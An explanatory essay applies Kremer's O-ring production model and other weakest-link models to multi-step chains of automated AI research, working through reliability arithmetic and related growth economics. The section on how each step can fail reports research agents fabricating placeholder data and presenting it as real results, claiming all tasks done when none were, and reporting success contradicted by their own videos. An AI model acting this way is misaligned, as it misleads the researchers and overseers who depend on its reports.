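# Weakest-link production models applied to chains of automated research tasks

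## Chains of automated research steps and the claim about reliability

Weakest-link production is a term from economics for work in which good steps cannot make up for a bad one. Strictly, it means that output equals the quality of the worst step, but the term is also used more loosely for any process that one bad step can ruin. The best-known model of the looser kind is Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring production function, in which output is proportional to the product of the qualities of all the steps.

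AI research seems to fit the weakest-link model. A machine-learning project passes through many steps, from reading earlier papers to writing up the result, and AI systems now do a growing share of them. A bug in one step can make the work on all the others useless. If the model does fit, a small increase in the success rate of individual steps should greatly increase the number of sound projects. The arithmetic behind this claim is simple, but it depends on assumptions about research that may not hold.

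An AI agent is an AI model that works towards a goal over many actions, using tools such as a code editor or a web browser. Research agents take a question, or sometimes only a topic, and produce a finished paper. One well-known system, The AI Scientist, generates ideas, writes and runs the code to test them, and drafts the manuscript. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) describes one version that starts from a template and another that doesn't need one. People disagree about how much such systems can do unaided. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) found that agents could do the engineering but did not produce a paper of top-conference standard.

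Most automated research systems are pipelines. *ScientistOne* (2026) describes how a summary of the literature shapes the hypothesis, the hypothesis determines the experiment, and the results feed into the manuscript. A step is one unit of work in a research project, such as cleaning the data. A chain is a sequence of steps in which each step uses the output of earlier ones.

There is no agreed list of steps in AI research. Owen (2024), in *Automation of AI R&D*, interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers and sorted their work into six areas: creating hypotheses, designing experiments, running them, analysing results, communication, and studying other people's work. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, divide the work by job. Research scientists choose hypotheses, design experiments and interpret surprises, while research engineers write the code, watch the runs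 and fix the bugs. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, use four activities. A ten-step chain divides the same work slightly more finely, and ten is a convenient number for arithmetic.

### Ten steps, and how each can fail

Suppose someone asks an agent whether a new way of filtering training data makes a small language model better at arithmetic. The agent reads the literature (1), picks a hypothesis (2), designs an experiment (3), prepares the data (4), writes the code (5), runs it (6), measures performance (7), analyses the numbers (8), draws a conclusion (9) and writes the paper (10).

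Errors can start when a system reads the literature. A language model may make up a source or misstate a finding, and *AutoResearch AI* (2026) warns that such hallucinations enter the experimental plan, where later stages reuse them. At the hypothesis step, The AI Scientist often produces very similar ideas from one run to the next. The experimental design may also not fit the data. In *MLReplicate* (2026), a benchmark of autonomous research systems, a system called Tiny Scientist succeeded every time on simple text classification but collapsed when its planning module introduced a mixture of data types, a mistake that carried through to the later stages.

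Data preparation can cause leakage, in which information from the test set gets into the training set and makes a model look better than it is. Human scientists make this mistake too; *scicode-lint* (2026) cites a count of 329 affected papers in 17 fields. Code can also run without errors and still compute the wrong thing. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (2026) describes subtle bugs in AI-written code that spread through a research pipeline without causing obvious failures.

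Experiments often fail for plainer reasons, such as a missing software package or a dataset that will not load. *AutoResearchClaw* (2026) describes a pipeline in which a check at stage 17 blocks the drafting of a paper if there are no usable measurements. In one set of tests, 11 of the 13 invalid runs stopped there because of problems at earlier stages. Without such a check, the outcome can be worse. According to *SciIntegrity-Bench* (2026), log analyses have shown agents generating placeholder data after their code failed, then reporting results as if the analysis had worked. This may not be common. *OmniScientist* (2026) counted one rejection for untraceable numbers in 36 runs, about what one would expect of a system that normally copies its figures from real program output.

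At the measurement step, a multi-agent system in *Agon* (2026) reported success rates for manipulation tasks while its videos showed objects floating and grippers closing on empty air. At the analysis step, an agent can try many variants and report the one that happened to do best. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) lists this post-hoc selection as one of four pitfalls of AI scientist systems, along with leakage, poorly chosen benchmarks and misuse of metrics. The conclusion may then claim more than the experiment supports, and the paper may report success where there was none. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, cites a test in which an agent claimed to have completed all eight of its tasks, but verification confirmed none.

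Some of these failures are easy to notice, such as a missing package that stops the program, but silent errors leave the output looking normal. Silent errors include leakage and fabricated steps, in which the agent invents a result instead of doing the work. Reading the finished paper may not help much in finding them, since the pitfalls Luo and colleagues describe are easy to overlook without the logs and code. A project is spoiled if an error in at least one step makes its main conclusion worthless.

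### What the multiplication gives

Per-step reliability, or q, is the probability that the agent does a step correctly. Kremer defines q more broadly, as the share of the product's value that survives the step. The project success rate is the probability that a project ends with no value-destroying error in it. With n independent steps, this rate is the product of their reliabilities, or qⁿ if they are all equal.

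If each of the ten steps in the data-filtering project is 95% reliable, and all ten have to come out right, the chance of a sound result is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. At 99% per step, about 90% of projects are sound, and at 90% only about 35% are. Raising per-step reliability from 95% to 99% therefore improves the average step by 4% but increases the number of sound projects by 51%, and this difference grows with the length of the chain.

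| Per-step reliability | Sound projects, 10 steps | Sound projects, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% |
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

None of these percentages is a measurement, and they depend heavily on what counts as a step. *TianJi-Environ* (2026), on an agent for atmospheric science, reports 644 tool actions in one study, of which 635 (98.6%) succeeded. If every action were a step in the formula, a study of that length would succeed about once in 9,000 attempts. This one still reached a finding, if a weak one, presumably because an agent can see that a command has failed and try something else. A count of successful actions also misses commands that run without error but do the wrong thing. The steps that belong in the formula are therefore larger than tool calls, and their reliability is harder to observe.

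In tests, accuracy does decline along the chain. *Openhagen Worlds* (2026) puts agents through simulated investigations with several stages, each ending in an answer. Among the runs that reached the end, a model labelled Flash got the first stage right 81% to 85% of the time. On successively longer levels of the test, it got 55% of third stages, 49% of fifth stages and 38% of eighth stages right. The later stages were no harder in isolation, but they depended on what was true in earlier stages and on records the agent had to keep. Still, accuracy fell less than simple multiplication would imply. If each stage needed all the earlier ones and carried the same risk as the first, the eighth would be right 19% to 27% of the time.

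### The argument in five premises

Economists call inputs complements when each is worth more if the others are better. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* gives the example of a recipe, where following most of the steps is not good enough. The argument for treating research the same way depends on five premises.

1. Every step is essential. The project cannot do without clean data or a correct measurement, and extra care over one does not replace the other.
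2. An error at one step destroys most of the project's value. A result with leakage in it is close to worthless, however good the writing.
3. Errors at different steps are independent. An agent that has mishandled the data is neither more nor less likely to get the code wrong. Without this, nobody may simply multiply the ten probabilities together.
4. Nobody catches and repairs errors on the way. Otherwise an agent that gets a step right 95% of the time at the first try could end up with a much higher figure.
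5. More attempts cannot replace better ones.

The conclusion is that reliability multiplies output: for a given number of projects, the quantity of sound research rises and falls with qⁿ.

The first four premises produce the formula, and the fifth rules out making up for lower reliability just by running more projects. With ten steps per project, 151 projects at 95% reliability per step produce as many sound results as 100 projects at 99%. A laboratory with cheap agents could run the extra projects, but the larger batch would also contain about 61 spoiled projects, against about 10 in the smaller one, and someone would have to separate them from the sound ones.

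### Who has made the argument

No published work seems to assert all five premises about AI research and draw the conclusion from them. Several come close from different sides.

Liang (2026) states the multiplication most plainly in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, a model of how much human effort AI-assisted work of any kind still requires. Liang treats a task as a string of decisions, each of which the agent gets right independently with the same probability. Over 100 decisions, an agent with a 99% chance of getting each one right has a 36.6% chance of getting them all right. At 95% per decision, that chance falls to 0.6%. Liang takes the point from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who calls the climb from 90% to 99% to 99.9% the "march of nines", in which each new nine takes about as much engineering effort as the last.

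Liang's conclusion from this is more about human inspection than output. To keep each stretch of work above a target reliability, a person must stop and inspect it at regular intervals. For a target of 80%, that means every 4 steps if each step succeeds 95% of the time, and every 22 if each succeeds 99% of the time. A task twice as long therefore needs twice as much inspection. Liang puts frontier research in the hardest category, where the work is new and the agent cannot check itself. Most of the paper's simulations assume 95% success on routine decisions and 30% on novel ones. Although assumed, these values suggest how much it matters that the ten-step example treats all steps as equally reliable. Replacing one of its 95% steps with a 30% step lowers the project's success rate from 60% to 19%.

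Gans and Goldfarb's *O-Ring Automation* applies a multiplicative production model like Kremer's to jobs, though not to research specifically, and shows that automating one task changes the return to automating the others. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) formally models AI research but leaves out reliability. It treats research tasks as complements, so plenty of work on one cannot fully offset a shortage on another. But it describes AI by the share of tasks AI can do at all and by its output per unit of computing power, neither of which is an error rate.

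People who build and test research agents mostly say that errors compound, without giving the formula. The closest to a measured claim is in *Imaging-101* (2026), which tested seven models on computational imaging problems in science. The best model's end-to-end pass rate was more than four times the worst one's, and the paper attributes this wide spread to gaps at single stages that compound. This is a small-scale example of the O-ring claim from a neighbouring field. It is an imperfect example because some runs failed even when both the plan and the individual functions were right. The pieces did not fit together, and figures for single steps do not include that risk. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) likewise places many of the most important limitations at the boundaries between stages.

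In 2024, Owen identified reliability as an obstacle to automating AI research, based on interviews. According to Owen, interpreting results requires high reliability, but reliability is less crucial in debugging because a fix is easier to verify.

*The Industrialization of Research* (2026) makes the most sweeping claim, that in a closed AI pipeline errors "compound silently across the full cycle". Its reasoning differs from Liang's and partly conflicts with it. Human science catches mistakes because the people who check a result have different equipment, training and incentives from those who produced it. In a closed pipeline, the checker at the third stage shares the assumptions behind a bias introduced at the first. This supports the premise that errors go uncaught, but only by giving up the premise that they are independent. The tenth-power calculation depends on that independence, so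 an argument that combines it with silent compounding needs to explain how both can hold.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that a research programme meant to make AI systems safe could, at any stage, produce compelling output containing critical errors that neither people nor agents spot. Its owners would then be confident in a system that they had failed to align. The O-ring formula cannot represent that outcome, because the lowest value it allows for a spoiled project is zero, and a wrong safety result that people act on is worth less than that.

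## Kremer's O-ring production function

In *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, Kremer (1993) named his formula after the rubber seals on the space shuttle Challenger. The shuttle had thousands of components, and it exploded in 1986 because it launched at a temperature that made one of them, the O-rings, malfunction. Kremer also notes that garments with slight imperfections sell at half price and that a company with an excellent product can fail because of bad marketing.

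The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident traced the loss to one joint in the right-hand booster rocket and found that no other part of the shuttle had contributed. This fits the model well, but the joint also had a second O-ring as a backup. According to the Commission, tests in 1977 showed that pressure bent the joint open instead of closing it, which could leave the second ring unable to seal when the first was failing. In December 1982, NASA reclassified the joint as a failure point without a backup. Multiplying the two rings' separate chances of failure would have underestimated the risk of losing both, because the same movement of the joint threatened both rings.

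### The formula

Kremer considers a firm whose product takes n tasks. Its expected output is:

E(y) = k^α (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ) nB

| Symbol | Meaning in Kremer's paper | Counterpart in a research chain |
|---|---|---|
| E(y) | Expected output | Expected value of the research |
| n | Number of tasks | Number of steps |
| qᵢ | Expected share of the product's maximum value that survives task i | Per-step reliability |
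| k | Capital | Computing power, for instance |
| α | How strongly output responds to capital | How strongly research output responds to computing power |
| B | Output per worker with one unit of capital and no mistakes | Value per step of a faultless project |

Capital enters in a standard way, so a 1% rise in k raises output by about α%. The factor nB is what n workers would produce with one unit of capital if they made no mistakes, since Kremer assigns one worker to each task for simplicity. The middle factor, qⁿ, is the project success rate, which measures the share of projects that are sound but not how much a sound project is worth.

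A q of 0.95 can describe a worker who does the task perfectly 95% of the time and makes the product worthless the other 5%. It can also describe one who always loses 5% of the product's value, or one who has a 50% chance of perfect work and a 50% chance of a mistake that costs 10% of the value. Kremer assumes that firms care only about the average value retained, so these workers are equivalent to them.

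If each of ten independent research steps preserves 95% of a project's value on average, the average project keeps about 60% of its value, but the spread across projects depends on how the losses occur. If each step has a 5% chance of a fatal error, about 60% of projects are perfect and 40% are worthless. If each step always loses 5%, every project is worth about 60% of the maximum. If each step has a 50% chance of losing 10%, only about one project in 1,000 is perfect, but none is worth less than about 35%. The difference would matter to a laboratory using the results, because it could build on mildly flawed projects but would have to find and discard the worthless ones.

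Like the argument about AI research, Kremer's model assumes that mistakes at different tasks are independent. It also assumes that quantity cannot replace quality within a chain, so two mediocre copywriters, chefs or quarterbacks cannot replace one good one. Models more usually treat a worker who is half as good as half a worker, which means a firm can hire two instead. The equivalent assumption for research is that two careless analyses of the same data do not add up to a careful one.

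Kremer assumes that quantity cannot substitute for quality, but only within a single production chain. Firms in his model can replicate the whole chain as many times as they like. The argument about AI research requires a stronger assumption than Kremer's, that more attempts cannot replace better ones.

### Why good workers end up together

Suppose a firm replaces the worker at task i with a slightly better one and changes nothing else. The extra output per unit of skill is:

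∂y/∂qᵢ = nBk^α × (the product of all the other q's)

This gain is larger when the other workers are better. Differentiating again with respect to the product of the other q's gives nBk^α, which is always positive. This positive cross-derivative makes the tasks complements. In a ten-step research chain, raising the reliability of one step by one percentage point adds 0.63 points to the project success rate if the other nine steps are each 95% reliable, and 0.91 points if they are each 99% reliable.

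A firm with good workers in all its other jobs therefore gains the most from another good worker and will bid the most for one. As a result, workers of similar skill end up in the same firms. This sorting also maximizes total output. For example, suppose there are two careful workers with a q of 0.9, two careless ones with a q of 0.5, and a product that needs two tasks. If workers are paired by skill, expected output is 0.9² + 0.5² = 1.06 units. If each careful worker has a careless partner, it is 2 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.90 units. Kremer thinks this helps to explain why McDonald's does not hire famous chefs, and why secretaries at investment banks earn more than secretaries at retail banks.

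Not all work is like this. If a second pilot is on board only in case the first fails, a good backup is most valuable next to a bad pilot, and Kremer notes that it is then best to pair the strongest with the weakest. Sorting can also be incomplete. *Automation Experiments and Inequality*, a 2025 extension of the model to workers with two tasks each, predicts that colleagues who are better at one task will be worse at the other, but notes that substitutable workers or imperfect matching would weaken the pattern. According to *Competitive Many-to-One Matching* (2026), Kremer and the economist Eric Maskin showed in 1996 that a wider spread of skills can tip an economy from mixed workforces to segregated ones.

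AI models have no labour market to sort them. A chef who works at one restaurant is not available to another, but a developer can run as many copies of a model as its computers allow. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), a single agent takes each research task through six stages, from planning to a review of its own report. Using one model throughout does not guarantee perfect matching, because a model can be much better at some stages than at others. Designers can also mix models, as in *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026), where the system used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as its researcher and Claude Opus 4.6 to fix code and criticise the work.

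If the better model is too expensive to use for everything, the formula implies that using it for every step of some projects is better than using it for some steps of every project. The advantage can be very small, though. Suppose a laboratory runs 100 ten-step projects and can afford a 99% reliable model for half of the work, with a 95% reliable model for the rest. Concentrating the better model in 50 projects gives about 75 sound results, and spreading it evenly gives about 74. This advantage could easily disappear if some steps matter more than others. Kremer allows for such differences, giving the example of an orchestra whose output might depend more on the violinist than on the cellist.

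### How steeply output rises

When workers of equal skill work together, the product of the q's becomes qⁿ, so small differences in skill produce large differences in output. Capital makes the effect larger, because careful workers waste less of a firm's spending on equipment, which makes it profitable to give them more equipment. At a given price of capital, output is then proportional to q to the power n/(1 − α) instead of n. If α were one third, the exponent for ten tasks would be 15, and an increase in q from 0.95 to 0.99 would raise output by 86%, compared with 51% when capital is fixed. For AI research, this would mean giving more computing power to the more reliable agents.

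Kremer uses this steepness to explain why some countries are so much richer than others. He cites Gregory Clark, who found that in early twentieth-century textile mills, one New England worker did as much as 2.3 German workers or nearly six Indian workers on the same equipment. If the work consisted of ten tasks whose qualities multiplied, a 20% gap in q would produce a sixfold gap in output. This calculation shows only that the formula could produce such gaps. Kremer accepts that each of the facts he lists may have other causes, and claims only that together they suggest the formula is relevant.

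The steepness also depends on more than complementarity. Workers would still sort by skill if output were proportional to the product of the q's raised to some small power, because the cross-derivative would still be positive. But if that power is below 1/n, output rises less than in proportion to skill. With ten steps and a power of 0.05, going from 95% to 99% reliability would raise output by only 2%. So even good evidence that research steps are complements would not show that output rises steeply with reliability. Kremer treats which case holds as an empirical question, and the answer presumably differs by industry.

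### Bottlenecks

In an example of Kremer's, all the workers in an economy become half as good at two tasks, say machine maintenance and accounting. Output falls by 75%, because ½ × ½ is a quarter. Sorting does not change, and the best workers still work with the best. But the return to skill at every other task also falls by 75%, because workers at those tasks now contribute to a product worth a quarter as much. They have less reason to invest in education, which lowers q further.

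The return to skill at each of the two weak tasks falls by only half, because the other task's weakness lowers it but the task's own weakness does not. If all tasks started out equally good, an extra percentage point of quality is now worth twice as much at a weak task as anywhere else.

In AI research, the weak steps may be those that need judgement. The agents in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* managed the engineering. The human experts mainly criticised one project for never making clear why its subject mattered and the other for drawing a general conclusion from limited experiments, and better code would not have fixed either problem.

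There is similar evidence from neuroscience. *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline* (Horstmann, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on the software for experiments that use light to control the nerve cells of flies. The agents could solve several stages but could not complete all of them in succession. They struggled most when they had to judge their own solutions without a predefined criterion. Both studies are consistent with the bottleneck explanation, but neither tests whether the losses from weak steps multiply.

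Kremer's argument about education applies less well to AI. In his economy, people decide separately how much to learn, and the payoff depends on how skilled their colleagues are. When employers cannot observe skill perfectly, people invest too little, and a whole country can get stuck at a low level of skill. A company that trains a model to do every step can work on several weak skills at once and keep the combined gain. It is more likely to be limited by not knowing how to train good judgement.

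### How many steps to attempt

Kremer also lets firms choose the number of tasks, n. For example, a manufacturer can build a simple $150 video recorder or an $800 one with a timer and remote control, and a farmer can scatter seeds and wait or build terraces and irrigation ditches. Let B(n) be the value of output per task when nobody makes a mistake. Kremer assumes that B rises with n, at least up to a point, but that each extra task raises it by less than the one before.

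Leaving capital aside, each worker produces qⁿB(n) on average. To find the n that makes this as large as possible, take the logarithm, n log q + log B(n), and set its slope to zero. The result is:

−log q = B′(n)/B(n)

The left side is roughly the chance of a mistake in one more task, and the right side is the proportional increase in value from adding it. If q rises, the left side falls, and adding tasks is worthwhile until the right side has fallen by the same amount. More reliable workers therefore make more complicated products, which fits the fact that rich countries tend to specialise in goods such as aircraft and poor countries in textiles.

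Kremer does not specify B(n). If it is, for example, the square root of n, agents with a per-step reliability of 95% should take on projects of about 10 steps, and agents at 99% should take on projects of about 50. Both groups would complete 61% of their projects. The more reliable agents would fail just as often because their projects would be longer, but they would produce more than twice as much value per step. With other choices of B(n), the two success rates may differ. Still, comparing two agents by the share of their projects that succeed would be misleading if one of them gets much longer projects.

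A longer project, in this sense, has more places where something can go wrong, such as a second dataset or another round of training. Splitting the same work into smaller tasks does not make it longer. Kremer uses the example of a waiter, whose job an economist could treat as a single task with a q of 0.97, or split into order-taking, serving and payment, each with a q of about 0.99. The three values multiply to the same 0.97.

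The division of a research project into steps is just as arbitrary. Ten steps at 95% reliability give the same overall reliability as six stages, the number used in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, at about 92%. A per-step figure therefore means little without the list of steps it belongs to. Raising a reliability measured on six large stages to the tenth power gives the wrong answer.

### Catching defects between stages

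In the basic model, the order of the tasks does not matter. Kremer also describes production in stages, with a chance to detect mistakes between them. For example, one of Rembrandt's assistants would prepare the canvas and another would paint most of a figure. If the work was acceptable, Rembrandt would add the face and hands. In the staged version, a worker either succeeds or destroys the item, and nobody does further work on a defective one.

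The best workers then belong at the end, because a late mistake destroys more accumulated work. Let pᵢ be the price of an item after stage i. A worker with skill q turns an input worth pᵢ₋₁ into an output worth pᵢ with probability q, so if firms make no profit, the wage is q·pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁. Prices rise with each stage, so extra skill earns more at later stages. If a better worker at an early stage j swapped places with a worse one at a later stage i, their combined wages would rise by (pᵢ − pⱼ)(qⱼ − qᵢ).

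Suppose a product has two stages, one done by a careful worker with a q of 0.9 and the other by a careless worker with a q of 0.5. A finished item takes an average of about 3.3 attempts across both stages if the careful worker goes last, and about 4.2 if the careful worker goes first.

Kremer credits this result to Joel Sobel. Sobel (1992), in *How to Count to One Thousand*, studied a person counting banknotes who has to start again after every mistake. If each step succeeds with probability p, the expected number of steps to complete a task of length n is (1 − pⁿ)/[(1 − p)pⁿ]. For ten steps, that is 13.4 at 95% reliability and 10.6 at 99%. Raising reliability from 95% to 99% therefore increases output per unit of work by 27%, compared with 51% if every project runs to the end even after a mistake. The gain is smaller because noticing mistakes at once already avoids much of the wasted work.

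Sobel assumes that people know when they have made a mistake. If they don't, he warns, dividing a task into smaller parts need not help. This is a serious limitation for AI research, where many errors are silent. The research system in *The Agentic Scientist* (2026) runs in phases. The first phase produces a program that determines which comparisons to run, and the manuscript is based on the results. Some runs also include an early check that the initial program can complete its full workload, which will stop a program that crashes but not one that finishes with the wrong answer.

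Research also differs from painting in that its intermediate products are easy to copy. A botched face may ruin the canvas, but a faulty conclusion leaves the data and code intact, so only the conclusion needs redoing. Data leakage discovered at that point takes far more work to fix, because the experiments and analysis have to be repeated as well. If mistakes come to light only at the end, a laboratory with one especially reliable agent might do better to assign it to data preparation than to the final step.

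## What it means for reliability to multiply output

Kremer's formula is one of several rules for calculating a project's quality from the quality of its ten steps. The simplest rule adds the qualities, so a strong step makes up for a weak one. Kremer's O-ring rule multiplies them, and the strict weakest-link rule sets the project's quality equal to that of its worst step. The choice of rule determines how much a laboratory gains from improving a step and which step it should improve first.

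### Four rules compared

Economists often use a fourth rule, which they can make more or less strict. It depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one input can replace less of another. The quality of the project is then:

Q = [(q₁^η + q₂^η + … + qₙ^η)/n]^(1/η), where η = 1 − 1/σ

Charles Jones notes in *Intermediate Goods and Weak Links in the Theory of Economic Development* (2010) that statisticians call this formula the power mean. It gives the ordinary average when η is 1, the geometric mean when η is 0, and the harmonic mean when η is −1, and it approaches the minimum as η goes to negative infinity. Negative values of η correspond to elasticities of substitution below one. Jones finds these plausible for the goods that firms buy from each other, because electricity, for example, is a poor substitute for transport or raw materials.

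Suppose an agent is 90% reliable at nine steps but 50% reliable at the tenth, which is deciding what to measure. The table shows the quality of the project under each rule, and how much it rises if the reliability of one step, or of every step, increases by 10% (from 90% to 99%, or from 50% to 55%).

| Rule | Quality at the start | One of the best steps improves | The worst step improves | All ten improve |
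|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average (sum) | 86% | +1.0% | +0.6% | +10% |
| Constant elasticity, σ = 0.5 | 83% | +0.8% | +1.5% | +10% |
| Minimum | 50% | 0 | +10% | +10% |
| Product (O-ring) | 19% | +10% | +10% | +159% |

Improving one of the best steps by 10% raises the product by 10% but leaves the minimum unchanged, which makes it the clearest way to distinguish the two rules. If research followed the minimum rule, effort spent on any other step would be wasted until the worst step caught up. With an elasticity of one half, improving a good step helps slightly, and improving a bad step helps almost twice as much.

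Equal percentage improvements may not take equal effort, though. Raising a step's reliability from 90% to 99% removes nine errors out of ten, whereas raising it from 50% to 55% removes only one in ten. A laboratory could accept the O-ring rule and still start with the least reliable step, because a 10% improvement is probably easiest there.

When all ten steps improve together, the product is the only one of the four that rises by more than 10%. A project can therefore have a severe bottleneck even if its output is not very sensitive to general reliability.

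With σ below one, the constant-elasticity rule gives a result between the minimum and the geometric mean, which is 85% in this example. If σ were 0.1, the result would be 64%. The O-ring product is lower than any of these because it is the geometric mean raised to the tenth power, so every additional imperfect step reduces it.

The O-ring model and the strict rule give different results only when more than one step is imperfect, so some common illustrations of the O-ring model do not distinguish the two. In *Kremer's O-ring theory of economic development*, Collins (2013) gives the example of nine perfect workers whose output falls by half when the tenth botches the job half the time. Output would also fall by half under the strict rule, which takes the minimum.

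### Weak links in the study of growth

Charles Jones used the constant-elasticity rule to help explain why people in the richest countries have more than 50 times the income of people in the poorest. He observes that knowing how to make socks is not much use to a firm that cannot import knitting machines or rely on its electricity supply. Still, he found that the effects of complementarity were often smaller than one might expect, partly because firms can find substitutes. The effects may also be smaller for a research group that can switch to another dataset when the first is faulty.

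Jones also interprets Kremer's model as one of fixed proportions, in which extra units of one input are useless without the others. This is true only of the number of workers, not their quality. If a car needs one person to fit the brakes, a second adds nothing. But in Kremer's formula, doubling one worker's q would exactly make up for halving another's, so the elasticity of substitution between the q's is one.

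Economists have since applied the weak-link idea to AI. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, model the US economy as a set of tasks with an elasticity of substitution below one. They use a sum instead of a mean, and for their usual value of 0.5, leaving aside differences in the importance of tasks, it simplifies to:

1/Y = 1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂ + … + 1/Yₙ

Here Yᵢ is the amount of task i that the economy performs, and Y is total output. If machines could do an infinite amount of one task, its term would disappear from the right-hand side, but the other terms would remain. If the amounts of all tasks but one were infinite, output would equal the amount of the remaining task. If the other amounts are finite, output is lower than that.

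It follows that even perfect automation of part of the economy has a limited effect. Let s be the share of national income that currently goes to the automated tasks. Jones and Tonetti show that making those tasks infinitely productive would multiply output by:

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Software makes up about 2% of the US economy, so if the elasticity of substitution (σ) is 0.5, infinitely productive software would raise output by only about 2%. If cognitive work accounted for a third of the economy, automating all of it would raise output by 50%. These results depend heavily on σ. For cognitive work, the gain would be 14% if σ were 0.25, but output would more than triple if it were 0.75.

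Jones and Tonetti choose 0.5 for two reasons. Estimates of how easily capital replaces labour tend to be around that figure. Also, the share of income that goes to computers has fallen from about 4.3% to 3.0% since 2000 even though computing power has become vastly more abundant, as one would expect if computers were complements to everything else. Both facts concern whole economies, however, and provide little evidence about how well extra experiments could make up for a shallow reading of the literature.

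In the model's March 2026 version, economic growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075 if AI continues the historical pattern of automation. If the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, incomes become infinite around 2060, but only once the last weak links are gone. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) thinks economists expect less from AI than its developers do largely because economists see bottlenecks as serious constraints. But people who disagree about growth may also disagree about timing. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor expects automation to happen sooner than Jones does, and so predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest scenario.

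*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives the most relevant example for research. Computers can invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. This bottleneck limits the amount of work done, which is different from a bottleneck in reliability. An agent that reads a thousand papers an hour greatly increases the quantity of reading, but it may misstate the findings as often as before.

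The two kinds of bottleneck also arise for different reasons. In the growth model, infinite amounts of one task are of limited use because the elasticity of substitution is below one. In the O-ring formula the elasticity is one, so an infinitely good step would make output infinite, but no step can be more than 100% reliable. Making three of ten 95% steps perfect would increase the number of sound projects by 17%, because 1/0.95³ is about 1.17. An elasticity from the growth literature is therefore not enough on its own to predict how many research projects will be sound.

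### O-ring work and foolproof work

*The O-ring sector and the Foolproof sector* (Garett Jones, 2013) separates work in which one mistake can ruin the product, such as microchip manufacturing, from work in which it cannot, such as house cleaning. Jones calls these the O-ring sector and the foolproof sector. Two mediocre gardeners can do as much as one excellent gardener, which is not true of the chefs and quarterbacks in Kremer's examples.

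In an example from Garett Jones, workers with a q of 0.9 produce 90% as much as perfect workers in foolproof work and 81% as much in a chain of two O-ring tasks. Less skilled workers therefore do best in foolproof jobs, where their mistakes reduce output least.

He built the model to explain why national scores in mathematics and science predict large differences in economic growth between countries, but only modest differences in earnings among immigrants to the United States. In his model, skilled people can work in either sector, so competition makes their wages the same in both. Less skilled people work alongside some of them in the foolproof sector, where someone who is 10% less skilled earns 10% less. Large differences appear only between countries, because a slightly less skilled workforce produces much less in the O-ring sector.

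Research probably contains both foolproof and O-ring work. Collecting papers for a reading list is fairly close to foolproof, because two agents that each find half as many relevant papers as a better agent may together find about as many, if they search in different places. Deciding whether an experiment supports its conclusion is closer to O-ring work. A laboratory could use cheap agents to collect papers and save its most reliable agents for judging experiments.

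The model also suggests that prices and scores on short tasks can understate how much agents differ on longer chains. If one agent scores 99% on short tasks and another scores 95%, users who need only short tasks may see little difference between them and pay similar prices for both. On a ten-step chain, the better agent would still produce 51% more sound projects.

### How much a better step adds

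Suppose a laboratory runs N projects and each sound one is worth V. If spoiled projects are worth nothing and the O-ring assumptions hold, the expected value of its research is:

N × V × q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

Raising any one step's q by 1% raises this value by 1%. Raising the q of all n steps by 1% raises it by about n%. The gains compound, so for ten steps the increase is 10.5%. In economic terms, the elasticity of output is one with respect to each step's q and n with respect to the q of all steps together.

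These are proportional changes, so a 1% rise takes a step from 95% to 95.95% reliability. As in Kremer's bottleneck example, an extra percentage point raises output more at a weak step. The gain is about 1.1% at a step that is 95% reliable and 3.3% at one that is 30% reliable.

Even with an elasticity of n, each new improvement in an agent can be less valuable than the last, although each of Karpathy's "nines" takes about the same engineering effort. In a ten-step project, going from 90% to 99% reliability per step multiplies the number of sound projects by 2.6. Going from 99% to 99.9% adds only 9%, and the next nine adds less than 1%.

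With 100 steps, the first of these improvements multiplies the number of sound projects by almost 14,000, though mainly because there were hardly any to begin with. The second improvement, which adds the third nine, multiplies it by about 2.5, roughly what the second nine does for projects of ten steps. The third improvement adds 9%. Whether further work on reliability is worthwhile depends on how long the projects are, and a developer whose customers run both short and long projects might reasonably continue after the short ones had stopped benefiting much.

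### The most that reliability can add

If a project now succeeds with probability p, improving reliability can multiply the number of sound projects by at most 1/p, because the success rate cannot exceed 100%. For projects with ten steps, each 95% reliable, this limit is 1.67. For 100 steps at the same reliability, it is about 169, because hardly any of those projects now succeed.

Improving a step can raise output only until that step is perfectly reliable. In a ten-step chain, making one 95% reliable step perfect raises output by about 5%. If one step were only 30% reliable and the other nine stayed at 95%, perfecting the weak step would more than triple output, while perfecting all nine others would raise it by 59%. Equal percentage improvements in any step's reliability raise output equally, but the weak step has far more room to improve.

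Running more copies of an agent has no such limit in the formula. A laboratory with 100 ten-step projects at 95% reliability per step gets about 60 sound results. With perfect reliability, it would get 100. If it kept the same agents and doubled the number of projects, it would get about 120 sound results and 80 spoiled ones. If each project had 100 steps, it would have to run about 169 times as many projects to get as many sound results as it would with perfect reliability.

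In the formula, reliability and quantity both multiply output, so each makes the other more valuable. An extra 100 projects produces 60 sound results when each step is 95% reliable and 90 when each step is 99% reliable, so a laboratory with more computers gains more from reliable agents. A large enough laboratory will eventually run short of good questions or of people to read the results. It can then increase its output only by making a larger share of its projects sound.

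The limit of 1/p applies to a single round of research, but the results of one project often become inputs to others. Charles Jones studied a similar effect in whole economies. A power station needs banks, and banks need electricity, so an improvement in one industry also benefits that industry indirectly, through the others. He calls these connections linkages, which would exist even if the inputs were not complements.

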